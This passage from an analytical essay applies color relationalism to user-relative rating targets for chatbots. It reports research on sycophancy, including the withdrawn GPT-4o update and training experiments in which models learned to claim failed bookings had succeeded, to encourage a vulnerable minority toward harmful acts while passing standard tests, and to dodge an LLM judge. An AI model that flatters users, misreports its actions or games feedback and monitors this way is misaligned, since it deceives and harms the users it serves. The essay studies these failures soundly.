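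Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, take the opposite position, arguing that legitimate disagreement reflects the variety of human values and that researchers should preserve it as an end in itself. They cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25 percent of the disagreements in two preference datasets. They want developers to publish each annotator's labels. When an AI system has to reach a single decision, they suggest that it record the opposing views too, as courts record dissenting opinions.

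Their advice to publish individual labels seems right whichever view one takes of disagreement, because averaging loses information and readers who want an average can compute it themselves. It's less clear that disagreement is valuable in itself. Xu and colleagues don't want to preserve misclicks, and they admit that errors are hard to separate from legitimate differences. The 25 percent figure may also be too reassuring, because sorting disagreements by hand can show that a difference in taste is plausible, but not that either annotator would make the same choice three days later.

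Disagreement can also come from the material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies with language models as annotators. The models agreed more with people in the seven studies where people agreed more with one another (an average alpha of 0.61) than in the other seven (0.28). Ambiguous texts or instructions would explain this, but so would careless human labels, which would lower agreement with any other annotator.

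Defenders of the traditional view can reply that better noise models already allow for differences between raters. Chew and colleagues model a label as the sum of the item's true label, its difficulty, the rater's lasting tendency, and the chance effects of the occasion. Repeated labels can separate the lasting tendency from the chance effects. But Chew and colleagues also describe a version in which each rater has their own true label, so some of what looked like a rater's bias is correct for that rater. The same stable difference can reflect one person's ignorance of vitamin D or another's dislike of puns. To decide which, we have to know what the question was about and what the raters knew.

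### Reasons and changes of mind

One objection to the whole comparison is that raters give each other reasons and sometimes change their minds, whereas nothing Wy says could make Zed see yellow in the chip. This might suggest that raters, unlike Wy and Zed, are looking for an answer that is right for everyone.

Discussion resolves some disagreements. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), five researchers rated how demanding test questions were, with three rating each of 900 items, and then met to discuss their differences. Some had misunderstood a word or lacked the necessary knowledge, some differences were cultural, and a few people couldn't explain their own ratings. The researchers found the meetings useful for reducing individual biases and inconsistencies. Disagreements involving misunderstandings, gaps in knowledge or unexplained ratings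 would have failed the test for a relational target anyway. But people can also agree after a meeting because one of them gave in.

*EVADE* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem. In the VariErr dataset, annotators explain their labels and then, in a second round, judge whether the explanations support those labels. They can thus reject a label that has no good explanation without having to agree on a single label, so two labels with good explanations can both remain.

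Some disagreements also remain after people have clarified the question. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that revised its guidelines after a trial of about 50 items and then had five people label each item. They still disagreed about borderline cases. The paper argues that unclear guidelines can't be the main cause, because all five chose different labels for only about 1 percent of items. This is weak evidence, since five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4 percent of the time.

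If one user points out that the long necklace reply never mentions nickel allergies, the other may lower their score, because they have learned something about the reply. If the first user instead says "I only wanted a quick suggestion", the other can accept this completely and still want the long reply. Zed can give the same kind of reason by saying that the chip has no yellow in it as Zed sees it. So giving reasons doesn't show that one of them must be wrong. We have to see whether they still disagree once each has heard everything the other has to say.

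However, people can change what they want, whereas Zed can't change which shade looks unique green. A user who finds long replies tedious may come to appreciate them after a few help the user avoid a bad purchase. Keswani and colleagues found that some of the people who chose between kidney patients came to rely on fewer considerations over the sessions, while others seemed to vary at random. They ask whether an AI system should then follow a person's earlier judgments, the later ones or neither. The later judgments are probably better if the person has learned something, but the earlier ones probably are if the person has just become tired. The developer can't tell from a score which happened, so they would have to ask the user why they changed their mind.

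## How a user-relative target can be missed or gamed

Suppose two users' disagreement about an answer meets the conditions for a relational target, so the developer defines a good answer for each user as one that user approves of. It is then hard to see how a user could approve of a bad answer. Relationalists about color face a similar worry, and Cohen responds by describing three kinds of error: hallucinations, experiences with abnormal causes, and false beliefs about one's circumstances. Hallucination has no obvious counterpart here, because the user is rating a real answer. The other two apply fairly well to ratings, and with some additions they give four ways a user-relative target can go wrong.

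### Four kinds of error

In the simplest case, the model mispredicts the user. For example, someone who once told a chatbot that they teach history asks about knee pain and gets an answer full of comparisons to Napoleon's army. They dislike the answer, so it is bad by their own standard. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models for this fault by giving them stored facts about a user and a question to which some of those facts were irrelevant. The median model misused the facts in 53 percent of cases. This isn't the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that provoked the fault and counted a failure if any of three replies showed it. Larger models don't reliably predict users better. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, a reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse in every subject area than one with 7 billion from the same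 family.

The user may also judge in conditions other than those the target specifies. Suppose the target is what a user approves of on ordinary days. At two in the morning, after an argument, the user asks for a message ending a friendship and gives a thumbs-up to a cruel one. The rating is sincere, but it is poor evidence of what the user approves of on ordinary days, just as the sodium lamps gave Cohen poor evidence of his rental car's color in daylight. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, found that some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

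In the third case, approval has nothing to do with the answer's merits. A user asks whether their plan to open a café is sound, and the chatbot calls the plan brilliant and the user a born entrepreneur. The user approves, but would have done so even if the plan had been hopeless. This is like the telekinetic tomato, which Cohen counts as a source of error because it bypasses the eyes. Flattery is harder to rule out in this way because it works through reading the answer, as good advice does. To say that flattery wins approval in the wrong way, we have to say what the answer's merits are, and these may include encouragement when someone about to give a speech asks for it.

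Finally, the user may be mistaken about the situation. A user asks a chatbot to book a flight, the booking fails, and the chatbot says it succeeded, so the user gives it top marks. They are in an ordinary mood and value the right thing, a ticket, but they don't know they lack one, just as Sally didn't know about the experimenter's lighting.

Which of these count as errors depends on how much the target specifies. If a good answer is whatever the user approves of at that moment, only the misprediction is an error. If it is what the user approves of on ordinary days, the cruel message is an error too, but flattery that works on the user every day is not, and neither is a false belief the user never corrects. To count those as errors, the developer has to define quality by what the user would approve of with more information, which nobody can observe directly.

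### Changing the rater

Cohen's theory takes the perceiver as given and describes what color a thing has for that perceiver. The chip doesn't come to look greener by changing Zed's eyes, but a chatbot can win approval by changing its user. A developer who rewards the chatbot for approval makes any answer that wins approval more likely, including one that changes the user.

Vision adapts to what people look at. Staring at a red wall makes the chip look greener to Zed for a while, and a long look at the chip itself makes its green look weaker. For Cohen, Zed before and after adaptation are two values of S. In much the same way, a user who learns to like long replies by reading many of them is one value of S before the change and another after it.

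The comparison fails here because nobody selects the chip for its effect on Zed. A closer comparison would be a carpet seller who keeps repainting the shop's entrance until customers who walk through it find the carpets greener. But the effect would wear off within minutes, and the customers could look at the carpet again at home. A user who has come to depend on a chatbot's praise may have no such easy way to check.

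Rewarding a system for approval can favor changing the user. In an invented example, a user who writes short stories gives honest criticism a score of 4 and praise a score of 3. After ten replies that praise the stories, the user expects praise and scores it 5, and scores criticism 2. Over 30 replies, honest criticism earns 30 × 4 = 120, while praise earns 10 × 3 + 20 × 5 = 130. A system that maximizes total approval will therefore choose praise, even though the user preferred criticism at the start and, by those original scores, 30 replies of praise are worth only 90.

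If the developer rewards each reply separately, criticism initially scores higher than praise, by 4 to 3. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Some users prefer praise from the beginning, and a developer who retrains the chatbot every few months will collect ratings from people whom earlier versions have already changed.

### What users approved of

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days after the release finished. The update had made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning more likely to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

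According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developers had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. They had also changed other things, including how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the usual evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

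OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no measurements, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. The trial is more informative. If quality were just what those users approved of, the update would have been an improvement, and the testers' doubts would have been irrelevant.

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 500,000 interactions that Claude's users had rated. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could lead users to distorted beliefs, to value judgments that weren't their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. In all three categories, flagged conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

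This suggests that users' approval is a poor guide to whether they are being misled, but not that they prefer to be misled. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who readily defer to a chatbot may also rate generously.

### Does knowing the user make it worse?

A chatbot needs information about its users to personalize its answers, and it could infer from the same information what they would like to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 American students, who averaged 90 queries each. They gave five models ten stories of personal conflict, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The stories came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each storyteller to be in the wrong. They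 counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the storyteller had done anything wrong.

Each model answered with no information about a student, with the student's actual conversations, and with a short profile summarizing those conversations. The first column of numbers gives the percentage of sycophantic replies, and the others give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No information | With conversations | With profile |
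|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

Oddly, a short profile affected three of the models more than the conversations it came from did. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that accompanied the profile may matter more than the information in it. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic when it received unrelated conversations that didn't come from anyone in the study, so some of the effect on that model doesn't depend on information about the user.

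Nobody asked the students to rate the sycophantic replies, so the experiment doesn't show that the students would have approved of them. The replies were bad by the standard of the Reddit forum, which is sensible for advice about how to treat other people but isn't relative to the user.

Pulipaka and colleagues found even higher rates. In 200 of their cases, the stored facts included a belief or a description of the user, and the question called for a neutral answer. The median model gave a sycophantic answer in about 97 percent of these cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, did so in 59 percent. The researchers found these cases, too, by searching for failures, but the rate fell substantially when they removed the memories, so memory was at least part of the cause. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

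A developer could let the chatbot see only memories that closely resemble the question. When Pulipaka and colleagues did this with a strict threshold, sycophantic failures fell from 88 to 14 percent on average, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 percent, which is hardly better than having no memory. Telling models to use relevant memories but never to treat the user's opinions as facts gave a better balance. This is similar to scoring accuracy the same way for everyone and personalizing only the fit.

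Newer work examines chatbots that manage their own memories. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether they ignore, limit, update or use stored memories when they should. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies assistants that go along with a claim and then save it to a profile or a set of skills, where it can affect later answers. If an assistant records what the user said at two in the morning as a lasting preference, a rating made in unusual conditions will lead it to mispredict the user's ratings in ordinary ones.

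### Training on users who can be misled

Unlike these studies, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on the approval of individual simulated users to see what it would learn. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained model and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a second language model, which played the users.

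In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

In another, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

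If the target is each user's rating, personalization worked here, because the model gave both groups what they rewarded. A pooled reward model that didn't distinguish between users would probably have given everyone the sound advice. Targeting each user's ratings more accurately made the result worse for the people most easily harmed.

The simulated minority rewarded harmful answers because the researchers designed them to, so the experiment shows what training can do with such users but not how many there are. It also provides little evidence about slow changes like the story writer's. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding approval over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behavior, a result they attribute to unstable training. The model mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. It came closest to changing users in a third setting, where they were unsure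 whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterward, and the model learned not to mention the risks. The researchers acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic.

### Asking again later

A developer could wait to collect ratings until users know how things turned out. A rating given after the flight date would expose the false booking. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say how it would measure that.

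Waiting for later ratings makes data scarcer. If it takes 32 observations for a user's own data to match the group average, as in the earlier example, and users give a later rating for one conversation in ten, the developer will need 320 conversations with that user. Later ratings also reflect luck. The café may fail because of roadworks that no adviser could have predicted, and the owner may then blame good advice. Users never discover some errors, since a flattered writer may go on believing the praise.

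A longer wait also gives the chatbot more time to change the person who will do the rating. The story writer would rate praise 3 at the beginning of the year and 5 at the end. A developer who uses the later rating is choosing the user after those months as S and a situation in which the outcome is known as C. This is reasonable for flights, where the user has learned a fact and probably still wants the same thing. For the stories, it assumes that the later taste should count for more, even though that taste may only be a result of the praise.

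### The user's earlier or better-informed self

The developer could instead hold the chatbot to what users said they wanted before it had much chance to influence them. The writer might ask at the start to be told when a story doesn't work, and the chatbot would keep criticizing even after the writer began to prefer praise. ChatGPT already lets people write standing instructions, although users can change these at any time.

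Fixing S as last year's user prevents the chatbot from benefiting by changing the user, but people also change for good reasons. A user who once wanted short answers may have learned that longer ones save trouble, and shouldn't have to overcome an old instruction to get them. Last year's user did not necessarily have better judgment. Dispositionalists have the same problem if they fix the perceivers as the people of today.

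The target could instead be what users would approve of if they were fully informed. The user asking about the flight would need only one more fact, but the user asking about the café would need to know about the local market, their own tolerance for risk, and what running a café is like. That informed user doesn't exist, so the developer or the chatbot has to predict their rating, and the actual user can't easily correct a wrong prediction.

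A chatbot could also use this to justify manipulation. Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such text may not reveal what caused the advice, but it shows how easily a model can produce this justification. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system that replaces a user's value judgments with its own can disempower the user, even with good intentions.

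### Limits set by others

The last option is to let someone other than the user rule out certain answers. OpenAI says it will now block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the model is popular with trial users. In April 2025, this policy would have given more weight to the expert testers' doubts.

Outside judges can make mistakes too, and training can reinforce harmful behavior that they miss. Williams and colleagues used another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge was worse at noticing. Mixing in standard safety data left the harmful behavior largely unchanged, even when that data made up three quarters of the training material.

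Limits also take away things people may reasonably want. A rule against flattery, for example, could deprive a nervous speaker of encouragement. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others isn't bad in itself, and that the high ratings they found could reflect a lasting wish to defer. If so, a limit would prevent these users from getting something they would choose even after careful thought, and its defenders would have to argue that the choice is bad for them anyway.

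Limits that protect other people are easier to defend. The friend who receives the cruel message has an interest in its content, whether or not the user ever regrets sending it. However we specify the user's mood, the date or the user's information, the target won't reliably reflect that interest, because S is still the user.

Cohen's theory doesn't tell the developer which S and C to choose. Roberts reports that Cohen thinks there is no principled way to specify normal observers or normal circumstances. Cohen treats the standard observers used in industry as specifications designed for particular purposes. Such specifications work well for paint because buyers and sellers both want the colors to match. A chatbot's developer and its users may want different things, since a developer can profit from approval today that the user will regret next year. The users could choose S and C themselves,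 but they would choose at a particular time and with limited information, and someone would still have to decide which of their choices should count.
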